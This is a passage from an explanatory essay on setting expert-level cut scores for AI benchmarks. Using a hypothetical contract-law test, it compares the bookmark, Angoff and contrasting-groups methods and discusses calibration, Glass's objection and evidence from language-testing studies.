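Difficulty is also different from importance. A question about the deadline for bringing a claim might be near the end of the contract-law booklet because many lawyers forget the rule, yet a panel might consider it essential. An Angoff judge can think about each question separately, but a bookmark judge who wants to require the deadline question has to move the mark past every question before it, including difficult ones about shipping law that the judge thinks lawyers can miss.

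### How bookmark and Angoff cut scores compare

Direct comparisons don't show that one method is always stricter. Lin describes a study by Buckendahl and colleagues in which 12 teachers used a yes-or-no Angoff method and 11 used a simplified bookmark method on a 69-item mathematics test for seventh-graders. The cut score was 33.4 items with the Angoff method and 35.6 with the bookmark method. The judges' totals had standard deviations of 11.0 and 8.7 items, respectively, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of about four items, and chance could easily explain the two-item gap. The bookmark panel's cut score was based on the number of questions before the bookmark, so it didn't require a response probability.

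*Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger difference. Six professors applied the Angoff and bookmark methods to the same 250 questions, imagining a technologist on the first day after getting a licence. The cut score was 71.3% with the Angoff method and 64.5% with the bookmark method, which used a response probability of 0.67. Of the 2,622 candidates, 63% would have passed under the Angoff cut score and 77% under the bookmark cut score, a difference of 377 people.

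These judges did the bookmark exercise after hours of rating the same questions in other ways, so the two results aren't independent. They had no data on real candidates' results when they made their Angoff ratings, but the order of the bookmark booklet gave them some. The comparison also depends on the response probability. If the organisers had read the same marks at 0.80, the bookmark cut score would have risen, perhaps above the Angoff one.

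The bookmark method saves time, but a new panel may not reach the same result. The Korean schedule allowed 40 minutes for it, compared with four and a half hours for Angoff ratings and another question-by-question method together. In the literacy project, the National Research Council compared four separate sittings at 67%. Their median cut scores for basic arithmetic were 216, 271, 244 and 245. The lowest and highest, each from only five judges, differed by 55 points, slightly more than the 52 points between the judges' overall median cut scores for the basic and intermediate levels.

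### Calibrating a benchmark on people

Unlike an Angoff panel, which can start as soon as the questions are written, a bookmark panel first needs the questions' calibrated difficulties. For a cut score about lawyers, these have to be estimated from lawyers' answers to the questions.

Benchmark researchers already calibrate items with the Rasch model, but usually on models' answers. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, had nine language models answer each item 40 times. They kept only items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, because items that every model nearly always passes or fails do little to distinguish models. This is a sensible way to compare models, but a booklet ordered by difficulty for models would mislead a panel of lawyers, because models and people find different items hard. The panel might place its bookmark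 at a question that models often miss, although several later ones would be easy for any lawyer. The ability calculated from that bookmark would also be a position among models, so it would not measure the ability of a borderline lawyer.

The number of people needed depends on the precision required. With N people answering an item and a share P of them getting it right, the standard error of its Rasch difficulty is roughly 1/√(N × P(1 − P)). This gives the following 95% margins:

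| Lawyers answering each question | If 70% get it right | If 95% get it right |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±0.7 | ±1.4 |
| 200 | ±0.3 | ±0.6 |
| 1,000 | ±0.1 | ±0.3 |

In the five-item example, a change of 0.7 in ability moved the cut score by 12 points. With the original forty lawyers, an error of that size in the marked question's difficulty would not be surprising. Errors partly cancel out when judges mark different questions, but a developer should still aim for about 200 lawyers per question, or 20,000 answers for the whole benchmark. This is an estimate for this purpose, not an official minimum. *Comparison of the validity of bookmark and Angoff standard setting methods* (Yousefi Afrashteh, 2021) used a similar number, with 190 people taking a 32-item laboratory test.

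No lawyer has to answer every question. In the literacy survey, each adult answered only some of the questions, and analysts used the overlaps between sets to put all the items in one part of the survey on a common scale. Similarly, 400 lawyers could each answer a set of 50 contract-law questions that overlaps with other lawyers' sets.

The lawyers also don't have to be as representative as those in a human baseline. If the Rasch model fits, a stronger group finds every question easier by the same amount, so the differences in difficulty stay the same. Volunteers who score five points above average would therefore bias a baseline but not necessarily a calibration. The model would stop fitting if most of the volunteers were shipping lawyers, because the shipping questions would look easier than they are for other lawyers.

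A wrong answer key does more damage, because if the strongest lawyers reject the marked answer, the Rasch model can only treat the question as very hard and place it at the back of the booklet. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looked for this pattern in 114 models' answers to seven benchmarks. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others. When judges object that an easy question appears among the hardest, the organisers should check the key before explaining the statistics.

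### Benchmarks without easy items

Developers who want a benchmark to stay difficult often discard questions that current models can answer. Some of the remaining questions may still be easy for people, but on a knowledge test such as the contract-law benchmark, this filter probably removes many of the questions that a borderline lawyer could master.

Removing the first three of the five questions would leave those with difficulties of 0.6 and 1.5. A lawyer with an ability of 0.6 has a 50% chance of answering the easier one correctly, so at a response probability of 0.67 a careful judge would have no question to mark. A judge who felt obliged to mark one would choose the easier question, which implies an ability of 1.31 and a cut score of 56% on the two questions, but the lawyer the judge had in mind would average only 39%.

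School tests have a similar problem. Wyse (2015), in *The Issue of Range Restriction in Bookmark Standard Setting*, tried to match cut scores to measures of readiness for college and work, and found that the questions did not cover a wide enough range of ability. The problem appeared at several response probabilities and with different statistical models, and adding questions from an item bank did not necessarily solve it.

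The literacy survey had too few hard questions, and some judges told the committee that they could not confidently separate "intermediate" from "advanced" as a result. In the documents part, the median mark for the advanced level at 67% was between the last two of the 71 items. In every part of the survey, the judges' advanced cut scores varied at least about twice as much as their basic or intermediate ones. As with the Angoff method, an "expert" cut score therefore needs enough hard questions, but the booklet must also include some that a borderline expert would master.

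For a filtered benchmark, the developer can write easier questions, calibrate them on the same lawyers and include them in the judges' booklet but not in the model's test. The judges can then mark a question that the borderline lawyer would master, and the Rasch formula converts the ability level at that mark to a score on the hard questions alone. The cut score may look low, like the 39% here, because a competent lawyer would get most of the hard questions wrong.

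## The contrasting-groups method: comparing people already known to differ

In the contrasting-groups method, judges assess real people rather than imagining a borderline lawyer, as Angoff and bookmark judges must. They use evidence other than the test to sort these people into those who meet the performance standard and those who don't. Both groups take the test, and the organisers set the cut score where it best separates them.

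Zieky and Perie think this method has the strongest theoretical basis of those they describe, because it is the only one that estimates how often a cut score will misclassify people. Judges also find the task familiar, since teachers and supervisors assess people's skills as part of their jobs. The main difficulty is finding enough people whose skills someone can judge reliably.

For the contract-law benchmark, the simplest version uses occupation as the label. Suppose the developer tests 100 practising lawyers, who average 70, and 100 non-specialists (graduates who have never studied law), who average 50. Both groups' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The curves cross at 60, and scores above that are more common among the lawyers. With a cut score of 60, 16% of the non-specialists pass and 16% of the lawyers fail.

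### When one mistake is worse than the other

A cut score of 60 is the best choice only if the two mistakes are equally bad. A client may lose far more from relying on an incompetent adviser than from turning away a competent one. Suppose that wrongly calling someone competent is k times as bad as wrongly calling someone incompetent. The cut score then belongs where lawyers outnumber non-specialists by k to one. With μ₀ and μ₁ for the two averages and σ for the standard deviation, the lawyers' curve at a score x is

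e^((μ₁ − μ₀)(x − m)/σ²)

times as high as the non-specialists' curve, where m is the midpoint between the averages. Setting this equal to k and solving for x gives

cut score = (μ₀ + μ₁)/2 + σ²/(μ₁ − μ₀) × ln k

If k is 4, the cut score is 60 + (100/20) × ln 4, or about 67.

| Cut score | Share of people with exactly this score who are lawyers | Non-specialists who pass | Lawyers who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
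| 55 | 27% | 31% | 7% |
| 60 | 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 67 | 80% | 4.5% | 38% |
| 70 | 88% | 2% | 50% |

If each wrongly failed lawyer counts as one unit of harm and each wrongly passed non-specialist counts as four, a cut score of 60 causes about 80 units of harm and a cut score of 67 causes about 56. But the stricter cut score fails more than a third of the lawyers. If k were 10, the cut score would be 71.5 and most of the lawyers would fail. A more precise test would reduce this trade-off. If the standard deviations were 5 instead of 10, a k of 4 would move the cut score only to about 62, and about 5% of the lawyers would fail.

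The value of k can't be calculated from the test results. Zieky and Perie suggest asking the people responsible to imagine 100 test takers, 50 of them qualified, and to choose between passing them all and failing them all. If they would fail them all, the organisers ask again with 70 qualified people, and keep adjusting the number until the people responsible can't decide. If that happens with 80 qualified and 20 unqualified people, k is 4. As with an Angoff cut score, the developer should set k before anyone sees the model's score.

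### Published cut scores for clinical skills

Medical educators often use the method to set pass marks for simulator tests. *Contrasting groups’ standard setting for consequences analysis in validity studies* (Jørgensen, Konge and Subhi, 2018) collects results from several of these studies. In one test of basic keyhole surgery, 20 novices averaged 244 points with a standard deviation of 88, and 20 experts averaged 446 with a standard deviation of 52. The cut score was 358, where the two groups' score curves cross. This is slightly above 345, the midpoint between the two averages, because the experts' scores varied less.

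Two of the 20 novices passed and two of the 20 experts failed, so the observed error rate was 10% in each group. The fitted normal curves predict 9.8% for novices and 4.5% for experts. Jørgensen and colleagues recommend reporting both the observed and predicted rates, because in a group of 20 each person changes the observed rate by five percentage points. They acknowledge that the curves can't make up for a small sample, since each curve's average and standard deviation come from the same 20 people.

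Comparing the two figures can also expose mistakes in published data. In a study of a colonoscopy simulator, 15 trainees reportedly averaged 7.2 with a standard deviation of 1.1, and one of them scored above the cut score of 15.5. Jørgensen and colleagues treat this trainee as an outlier. But in a group of 15, nobody can score more than about 3.6 standard deviations above the average, or about 11 here, so at least one of the reported numbers must be wrong. The study may have reported standard errors, which are smaller, instead of standard deviations.

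Even the best available cut score may separate the groups badly. In another colonoscopy test, trainees averaged 41 and experienced doctors 107, but the doctors' standard deviation was 103. The two groups' score curves crossed at 93, and seven of the ten doctors failed at that cut score, so it would be useless for certifying individual doctors.

In *Using a novel virtual-reality simulator to assess performance in lumbar puncture*, a cut score of 16 points passed 22 of 73 novices and failed 5 of 19 experienced physicians. Both groups improved by at least two points on their second attempt, which is more than the cut score's 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points. A cut score based on first attempts would therefore be too low for people who have already practised on the simulator.

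### How judges label people

The original form of the method does not compare beginners with veterans. It takes people from the population that the test is for and has judges decide who is qualified. For the contract-law benchmark, partners in law firms could judge the lawyers they supervise. Zieky and Perie set four requirements for such judgements:

- The judges know both the person's skills and the level that the standard requires.
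- They judge only the skills that the test measures, so a partner should ignore a lawyer's punctuality and manner with clients.
- They judge the person's skills at the time of the test.
- They give their true opinion, with no reason to be strict or lenient.

The partners shouldn't know the test scores, or they may judge later lawyers by comparing their scores with those of the first few. They should also leave out anyone whose contract work they haven't seen.

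If the lawyers take the test first, the developer can use their scores to choose which of them the partners judge. Zieky and Perie suggest taking about ten people from each five-point range around the likely cut score, so that partners don't spend time judging lawyers who scored far from it, such as 30 or 95. The people chosen within each range must be representative of everyone in it. The developer then calculates the share of qualified people in each range and smooths out random ups and downs, for example by averaging neighbouring ranges. A reasonable goal is 100 people at each performance level. If partners consider only one lawyer in ten unqualified, finding 100 unqualified lawyers by random selection would mean judging about 1,000.

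Judges will still mislabel some people. Suppose a random tenth of each of the two original groups belongs in the other. The curves still cross at 60, but about 23% of each group now appears to be on the wrong side, compared with 16% under correct labels. Random labeling mistakes therefore make the test look worse than it is without moving the cut score.

A standard that all the judges set too low does more damage. If partners call lawyers competent when they are still slightly below the standard, those lawyers' scores will lower the cut score. Fleckenstein, Leucht and Köller (2018), in *Teachers’ judgement accuracy concerning CEFR levels of prospective university students*, compared the CEFR levels that 73 teachers of English at German secondary schools assigned to their pupils with the levels implied by a TOEFL test. The teachers ranked the pupils within each class fairly well but substantially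 overestimated their levels, so a cut score based on their labels would probably be too low.

### Borderline people and typical people

In the borderline-group method, judges name only people whose skills are neither clearly adequate nor clearly inadequate. The cut score is the group's median test score. If partners name 25 borderline lawyers whose median score is 61, the cut score is 61. Using the median limits the effect of mistakes, such as naming a lawyer who then scores 90.

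The calculation is easy, but suitable people are hard to find. Judges may also call someone borderline because they don't know the person well enough to decide, so Zieky and Perie advise checking the spread of the scores. If the 25 lawyers scored between 55 and 67, the partners probably had a similar person in mind. If they scored between 35 and 90, the median means little.

The three kinds of judgement can produce different cut scores on the same test. *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training* applied the Angoff, borderline-group and contrasting-groups methods to a rating scale for a medical procedure. The pass marks ranged from 63.4% to 70.6%, so a trainee who scored 67% would pass or fail depending on the method.

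The language tester Thomas Eckes developed a third way of choosing people, the prototype-group method, for onDaF, an online German test in which learners fill in the missing parts of words. He thought teachers would recognise a typical B1 learner more easily than one on the border between B1 and B2. Psychologists have found that people identify typical members of a category faster and more consistently than doubtful ones. In a chapter of Grotjahn's collection *Der C-Test* (2010), Eckes explains that teachers received the CEFR descriptions and named up to three typical learners at each level. They named 878 of the 3,651 people who tried out the test.

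Eckes placed the learners on a Rasch ability scale and used logistic regression to find the cut scores. For two neighbouring levels, the regression estimates how the chance of belonging to the higher level rises with ability, and the cut score is the ability at which that chance is 50%. Assuming normal distributions, the published averages and standard deviations are enough to estimate how many typical learners would fall on the wrong side of a cut score.

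| Boundary | Cut score on the ability scale | Typical lower-level learners above it | Typical higher-level learners below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 and B1 | −0.66 | 38% | 26% |
| B1 and B2 | 0.17 | 33% | 30% |
| B2 and C1 | 1.09 | 25% | 45% |

These error rates are high for learners whom teachers picked as clear examples. The test measures general ability in German, so some of the overlap may come from learners who speak well but spell badly. The labels are another likely cause, because the teachers worked in 38 countries and had no training in applying the CEFR levels. To limit the effect of odd labels, Eckes removed the top and bottom tenth of each level before calculating a second set of cut scores from medians. This is reasonable if those labels were wrong, but it also removes learners whose labels were right and whose test scores were misleading.

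Eckes then compared onDaF with DIALANG, another online German test linked to the CEFR. On DIALANG's writing section, 39 of the 113 learners whom onDaF had placed at B1 reached only A2, which suggested that onDaF's cut score for B1 was too low. Teachers who overestimate their learners, as the German teachers of English did, would cause this error. DIALANG may also have been too strict, or the learners may have been weaker at writing than at German in general. Eckes adjusted the cut scores to bring the two tests closer, but agreement improved only slightly.

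### How group sizes move the cut score

Non-specialists are cheaper to recruit than lawyers, so a developer might test 400 of them and only 100 lawyers. If the cut score is the point where half of the people with that score are lawyers, it rises from 60 to 67. A fourfold difference in group size has the same effect as a fourfold difference in cost, although nobody has decided that one mistake is worse than the other. The general formula therefore replaces k with

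k × (share of non-specialists)/(share of lawyers)

The extra factor is appropriate when the groups occur in the same proportions as among future test takers. If nine in ten candidates for a licence are competent, even a mediocre score probably belongs to a competent candidate, and the cut score falls to about 49 if both kinds of misclassification are equally serious. A benchmark developer has no such proportions, so the sensible choice is to weight the groups equally, by drawing each curve as percentages of its own group, and to report this.

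Group sizes affected the onDaF cut scores too. Teachers named 279 typical B2 learners and 177 typical C1 learners, which made the regression favour B2 in doubtful cases. Each teacher could name at most three people per level, so these totals are weak evidence of how common the levels are among test takers. Correcting for the difference in group size lowers the C1 cut score from 1.09 to 1.09 − ln(279/177)/2.08, or 0.87, where 2.08 is the slope of the regression. The estimated share of typical C1 learners who score below it then falls from 45% to 35%.

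Eckes (2017), in *Setting cut scores on an EFL placement test*, used the Youden index, which avoids this problem. The index adds the share of the higher group above the cut score to the share of the lower group below it, then subtracts one. Because it uses shares, testing more people from one group doesn't systematically change the result. For the lawyers and non-specialists, the index is highest at a cut score of 60. On an English test with 470 typical learners, the cut scores from this index matched the experts' labels better than those from logistic regression. This is limited evidence for the index, because the method picks whichever cut scores best fit the labels in that sample. A fairer comparison would apply both sets of cut scores to new learners.

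### GPQA's experts and non-experts

GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, looks like a contrasting-groups study. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023), who created it, had two groups answer the questions. Experts, who had or were studying for a doctorate in the question's field, got about 65% right. Guessing would earn 25%, and skilled non-experts trained in other fields got about 34%, even though they could search the web and spent over half an hour on a typical question.

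Rein and colleagues used this gap to show that the questions were hard and that clever non-experts couldn't simply look up the answers. They wanted such questions for research on how people can supervise AI systems that can answer questions their supervisors can't. They did not propose a cut score. The strongest GPT-4 system they tested scored 39%, closer to the non-experts' score than to the experts' 65%. Leading models have since passed 65%, so GPQA is now more useful here as an example of study design than as a test of new models.

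The cut score for an expert depends on how widely individuals' scores would vary on one common test, as well as on the two groups' averages. The results don't show this variation, because each question went to only a few people and different people answered different questions. If individuals in both groups had a standard deviation of 10 points, a cut score at the midpoint of the two averages, 49.5%, would misclassify about 6% of each group. Counting a false pass as four times as bad as a false fail would raise the cut score to 54%. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the midpoint would misclassify 22% of each group, and the same weighting would raise the cut score to 67%, above the experts' average.

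Rein and colleagues also used people's answers to select questions for the smaller GPQA Diamond set, favouring those that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This is a good way to find hard questions with reliable answers, but it exaggerates the gap between the groups. Suppose every expert has a 65% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of the other experts. If they keep only the questions that two experts both got right, those two will score 100% on the set, while new experts will still average 65%.

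To set a cut score for an expert chemist, for example, a developer would need to write down what such a chemist can do and have senior chemists sort colleagues into those who meet that description and those who don't. About 100 people from each group would then answer the same chemistry questions under the same conditions, and the developer could not use any of their answers to select the questions. Each science would need its own study, because GPQA's experts in one field served as non-experts in another.

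### Does a credential make the method circular?

GPQA's experts qualified by their education, and the 60% cut score for lawyers also relied on a credential. A critic could object that such a cut score is circular, because lawyers are judged competent by a standard that already assumes they are.

Taken literally, the objection is wrong. Lawyers are licensed independently of the benchmark, so the two groups could have scored the same. If the questions had been trivia about judges' personal lives, lawyers would probably have done no better than anyone else, and the developer would have learned that the test was useless.

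The objection does identify a real weakness, though. When the licence is the label, every lawyer is counted as competent, so the study cannot detect an incompetent one. If a lawyer who has forgotten all contract law fails with a score of 45, the result is counted as an error by the test, although the test was right. A self-taught landlord who passes with 75 is also counted as an error.

Suppose partners would judge 70% of the practising lawyers competent at contract work, and that these lawyers average 74 while the other 30% average 61, with a standard deviation of 8 within each group. The practising lawyers as a whole still average about 70, with a standard deviation of about 10. But the curves for competent and not yet competent lawyers cross at 67.5 rather than 60. Using the credential to define the groups would therefore have put the cut score 7.5 points too low, even if wrongly passing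 and wrongly failing someone were equally serious errors.

Much of this difference comes from the comparison group. Comparing lawyers with people who have never studied law shows which scores are more typical of lawyers, and even a weak lawyer can easily reach those scores. If the developer replaced the non-specialists with law students who average 64, the cut score would rise from 60 to 67, although the lawyers and the standard would be the same. The cut score of 60 is close to the Angoff panel's 62, but the two methods would not have agreed if the comparison group had been these law students.

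Medical educators have met the same problem. *Setting proficiency standards for simulation-based mastery learning* compared novices with specialists on a simulator for repairing hip fractures and set a pass mark of 91%. The same researchers had earlier worried that pass marks from this method are too low to show when a novice is ready for supervised surgery on patients.

When the groups' scores are far apart, the data barely restrict the cut score. In *Can virtual-reality simulation ensure transthoracic echocardiography skills before trainees examine patients?*, a cut score of 48 passed every experienced physician and no novices, as any other score in the gap between the groups would have. Two physicians with intermediate experience also passed, but comparing novices with experienced physicians can't show whether those two should have.

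A developer can rely less on credentials by having partners review anonymous samples of each lawyer's recent contract work, then comparing the resulting cut score with the one based on licences. If only the licences are available, the developer can still report that a score of 60 best separates practising lawyers from graduates without legal training. Calling 60 the cut score for a "competent practising lawyer" would require evidence that the lawyers above it are competent and that those below it are not.

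## Whether a cut score can be defended

The developer of the contract-law benchmark now has five cut scores for one test and one label, "competent practising lawyer". (The bookmark figures assume that the full benchmark gives the same percentages as the five-question example.)

| Cut score | Method | Practising lawyers who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Contrasting groups, both mistakes equally bad | 16% |
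| 62 | Angoff | 21% |
| 63 | Bookmark, response probability 0.50 | 24% |
| 67 | Contrasting groups, a false pass four times as bad | 38% |
| 75 | Bookmark, response probability 0.67 | 69% |

The model that scored 73 passes at the first four cut scores and fails at the fifth. The highest cut score is only 1.25 times the lowest, but more than four times as many lawyers fail at it, because many score between 60 and 75.

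Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of response probability and the weighting of the two mistakes, not from how judges see lawyers. Settling both in advance leaves less to argue about. The three methods give cut scores of 60, 62 and 63 with a response probability of 0.50 and equal weights, and 62, 67 and 75 with a response probability of 0.67 and the fourfold weight.

### How far apart the methods are in practice

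Real studies have found wider gaps. In 1989 the measurement specialist Richard Jaeger reviewed 12 studies that compared methods of setting cut scores on a total of 32 exams. For each exam he divided the highest cut score by the lowest, and the median ratio was about 1.5. At that ratio, if the most lenient method required 50%, the strictest would require 75%.

The ratio exaggerates the differences between methods, because it can't fall below 1 and any chance difference between panels pushes it up. It also hides which method was stricter. *A Meta-Analytic Assessment Of Empirical Differences In Standard Setting Procedures* (Bontempo, Marks and Karabatsos, 1998) therefore took over 90 comparisons between the Angoff method and another method, from ten articles, and divided each difference by the standard deviation of the Angoff judges' cut scores. The average was −0.02, so the Angoff method was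 about as strict as the others overall.

Individual methods seemed to differ from Angoff at first, but the results for the same pair of methods varied greatly between studies. Once Bontempo and colleagues allowed for that, only one method still differed from Angoff by more than chance would explain. They concluded that cut scores vary at least as much within a method as between methods, and suggested that organisations could choose whichever method is easiest to run. That advice goes too far, because with so few studies they could easily have missed real differences. The variation within methods is a good reason to repeat a study with new judges, whichever method the developer prefers.

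Some methods have a built-in tendency to set cut scores too high or too low. In the Nedelsky method, one of the oldest, judges cross out the wrong answers that a borderline person would reject and assume that the person guesses among the rest. If a judge crosses out two of five options, the chance of success is one in three. Cizek (1996), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*, notes that this scale has no values between 50% and 100%. A judge who thinks a borderline lawyer has an 80% chance must choose 50% or 100%, and Shepard reports that the method consistently gives lower cut scores than other methods in which judges rate individual items.

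Ricker describes a more reassuring study, in which the cut scores from seven methods all fell within one another's standard error of measurement. This is the amount by which luck typically moves one person's score, about five points on the contract-law benchmark. But a difference of that size can still matter a great deal for a group, because good and bad luck partly cancel out across many lawyers, while raising the cut score from 62 to 67 makes the test harder for each of them to pass.

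### Glass's objection

In 1978 the education researcher Gene Glass argued that cut scores were beyond repair. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every method either asks someone to judge how much is enough or starts from an arbitrary premise, such as full marks minus an allowance for mistakes.
2. Skill varies continuously, so no natural gap separates the competent from the incompetent. Methods contradict one another, and no further fact settles which is right.
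3. The choice between them has serious and unpredictable consequences.
4. Unless someone can make the choice much less arbitrary, educators should stop setting cut scores and find other ways to interpret results.

Glass called the process of setting cut scores "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined". James Popham accepted that it was judgemental but denied that it had to be capricious. Calling a decision "arbitrary" can mean that it depends on someone's judgement or that it was made thoughtlessly, and only the second is a criticism. A voting age of 18 is arbitrary in the first sense, since people's judgement doesn't suddenly change at that age, but there are good reasons not to set it at 3 or 40.

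Popham's reply answers the charge that cut scores are "capricious", but it doesn't refute much of the second premise. The reasons for ruling out 3 and 40 aren't enough to choose between 17 and 18. Similarly, a panel can give good reasons why a competent lawyer should score more than 30 on the benchmark but needn't score 95, and still have no decisive reason to prefer a cut score of 62 to one of 67.

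Many specialists came to accept that there is no correct cut score to find. According to Cizek, early work often treated a cut score as an unknown population value that a good enough study could find. Jaeger later wrote that a right answer does not exist, "except, perhaps, in the minds of those providing judgment". Cizek defines standard setting as properly following a rational set of rules, and compares it to due process in law. On this view, a cut score can be legitimate even though there was no right answer to discover. But following the rules doesn't guarantee a good cut score, just as a fair trial can end in a wrong verdict. A panel can follow every rule of the bookmark method while using a response probability that its judges don't understand.

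Popham, Ronald Hambleton and Michael Scriven also attacked Glass's conclusion, arguing that flawed standards are better than none. An examining board that has to license some people and refuse others will separate them somehow, and a valid test with a debatable cut score probably does that better than a hunch. Shepard accepted the argument only where people would be sorted anyway and the benefits outweigh the harm of misclassifying some of them.

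A law firm deciding whether to let a model answer clients without supervision meets Shepard's first condition, but a developer writing a press release does not. The developer could report that the model scored 73 and forty lawyers averaged 70, and nobody would be worse off if the release didn't say whether the model was competent. Glass's conclusion is therefore more persuasive for many AI benchmarks than it was for licensing exams.

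Shepard also thought the replies had not answered one criticism, that people just above and just below a cut score are almost indistinguishable. A test can therefore reliably separate people far from the cut score but not those near it.

### The charge of corruption

In *Limited aspects of reality*, Fulcher and Svalberg (2013) object to how cut scores changed language testing. When Robert Glaser introduced criterion-referenced measurement, the "criterion" was performance in real activities. He and a colleague gave the example of machinists, whom an employer can class as apprentices, journeymen or masters by the tasks they can do. Other writers then started using "criterion" for the cut score itself. According to Fulcher and Svalberg, specialists stopped asking what successful performance consists of and worked on the statistics of dividing a score scale.

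Fulcher and Svalberg object mainly to tests that are written for one purpose and later fitted with levels from an outside scale. For example, a university wants B2 because a government requires it, so a panel finds the corresponding score on an existing test, but nobody has studied what students do with the language. Fulcher and Svalberg want "validation by design, rather than validation by retrofit". The US Army did something like validation by design during the First World War. Its testers analysed the tasks in each trade, interviewed experienced workers, wrote trial tests from the results and tried them on groups with different levels of skill.

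The historical objection is partly about terminology, and a standard-setting panel can still use the original idea of a criterion. Fulcher and Svalberg themselves want testers of air traffic controllers to define minimum competence so that few incompetent people pass, which also requires someone to decide how much competence is enough.

But the complaint about retrofitting is right, and it applies to most claims that a model is an expert. Suppose that when lawyers work on contracts, they spend most of their time asking clients what they want, drafting clauses and spotting omissions. A test of a hundred short questions about legal effects would cover almost none of that work. Even if an excellent panel set the cut score, a model that scored above it would have shown only that it answers such questions as well as a competent lawyer.

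### Three kinds of evidence

If no true cut score exists, a defence has to rest on something other than accuracy. The measurement specialist Michael Kane divided the evidence for a cut score into procedural, internal and external evidence.

Procedural evidence concerns whether the organisers took sensible steps and the judges understood them. It includes the judges' qualifications and training, the description of the borderline person, and whether the judges say they would defend the result. The way the panel holds its discussion also matters. Cizek cites a review of research which found that people who already lean one way tend to become more extreme after group discussion. The effect is larger when they learn the group's average opinion than when they see the full range of opinions, and having judges write down their ratings privately reduces it. Procedural evidence can be enough to reject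 a cut score, because nobody should trust a panel that misunderstood its task, but sound steps alone don't establish that another panel would agree.

Internal evidence addresses that question, usually with a standard error. In an example from Cizek, 13 judges rate ten items twice. Their average rises only from 72.6% to 73.8%, but the standard deviation of their individual averages falls from 6.9 to 4.7 points, so the standard error falls from 1.9 to 1.3. As with the TOEIC panel, the second-round ratings are no longer independent. Ricker reports that some specialists therefore reject standard errors calculated from ratings made after the first round.

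A second panel that never meets the first avoids the problem. If two panels recommend cut scores C₁ and C₂, the standard error of their average is

|C₁ − C₂|/2

so panels that recommend 62 and 66 give an average of 64 with a standard error of 2 points. Two panels can agree by luck, so three or four are better. The results of such repetitions are mixed. Angoff panels that rated the same items in different years made similar estimates, according to Ricker, whereas the small bookmark panels in the American literacy project differed widely.

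Repeating the exercise with similar judges will not reveal a bias they share. Stone warns in *A Standard of Importance* that the choice of participants can matter as much as the choice of method. An editor's note to the article suggests that practitioners may worry more about patients, and educators more about students' careers. Jaeger's method addresses this by sampling each group with a stake in the result and adopting the lowest group median as the cut score. This favours the test taker, which may suit a school-leaving exam. When a developer tests its own model, the lowest median would favour the developer, so the highest would be easier to defend.

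Internal evidence also includes classification consistency, which is how often people would get the same result on another version of the test. Suppose the cut score is 62 and a lawyer's scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of five points, around their true score, which is the average they would get over many versions.

| True score | Chance of passing | Chance of the same result on two versions |
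|---|---|---|
| 62 | 50% | 50% |
| 67 | 84% | 73% |
| 72 | 98% | 96% |

For all practising lawyers, whose scores have a standard deviation of 10, two versions would correlate at 1 − 5²/10², or 0.75. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 84% of lawyers would get the same result on both versions, but most of them are lawyers who pass comfortably. Of those who fail the first version, about 39% would pass the second. These figures illustrate Shepard's point about people near the cut score, and a developer can calculate them for any cut score.

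External evidence compares the cut score with something outside the test, such as another test of the same skill or how test takers do afterwards. It is the hardest kind to collect, partly because people who fail an entrance test usually aren't admitted, so nobody can see how they would have done.

### University entrance in Flanders

Flemish universities require foreign applicants to have Dutch at level B2 and accept either of two tests, the ITNA and the STRT. In the oral part of both tests, candidates give a presentation and argue a point, but ITNA examiners mark only the language, while STRT examiners also mark the content. The written parts differ more, because STRT candidates write summaries and arguments, while ITNA candidates mostly choose answers on a computer. Both tests are formally linked to B2 through the procedure that European language testers normally follow.

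The B2 requirement for university entry seems to have little empirical basis. *One Framework to Unite Them All* (Deygers, Zeidler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 30 language testers from 28 European countries and regions. B2 was the only required level in nine of the 28 and one of several in another ten. Just one tester said that the requirement in their country had an empirical basis. A Slovenian tester recalled telling a university that "in Europe it's mostly B2", and the university chose B2. Others described universities copying competitors or keeping the level low to attract students. Ten testers said that B2 was enough to begin a degree, fifteen said that it was not or not quite, and five were unsure.

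*University entrance language tests* (Deygers, Van den Branden and Van Gorp, 2017) likewise describes the policy in Flanders as having no empirical basis. In the terms used for the contract-law benchmark, two organisations had taken some care in setting their cut scores, but nobody had carefully chosen the performance standard that those scores were meant to represent.

The two cut scores were also inconsistent. *The B2 Level and the Dream of a Common Standard* (Deygers, Van Gorp and Demeester, 2018) compared the oral marks of 82 candidates who took both tests within a week. It found that the examiners had interpreted B2 differently, even though the oral parts are very similar and their marking criteria come from the same CEFR descriptions. *University Admission L2 Tests* (Deygers, 2018) reports that overall scores on the two tests correlated at 0.77, which many test makers would present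 as a success. Yet the average marks differed by about 0.5 standard deviations in writing and 1.4 in speaking, and the chance of passing was 50% on the STRT and 35% on the ITNA.

At least 15 in every 100 candidates must therefore have passed the STRT and failed the ITNA. The share is higher if any did the opposite. As with the automated essay graders, the correlation did not show the difference in severity.

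Because universities accept a pass on either test, researchers had a rare chance to study admitted students who had failed one of them. Deygers and colleagues followed 20 foreign students, all of whom had taken both tests, through the 2014–15 academic year. Seven had passed one test and failed the other. Sixteen students had usable academic results, and the researchers counted the eight who passed at least half their courses as successful.

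| | Successful students | Unsuccessful students |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the STRT | 8 | 7 |
| Failed the STRT | 0 | 1 |
| Passed the ITNA | 6 | 6 |
| Failed the ITNA | 2 | 2 |

Half of the students who passed the ITNA succeeded, and so did half of those who failed it. Two students succeeded after failing it, and one of them passed her exams with honours. Another student, who isn't in the table, had failed both tests and entered a smaller university through its own test. Her marks were above average until she lost her visa.

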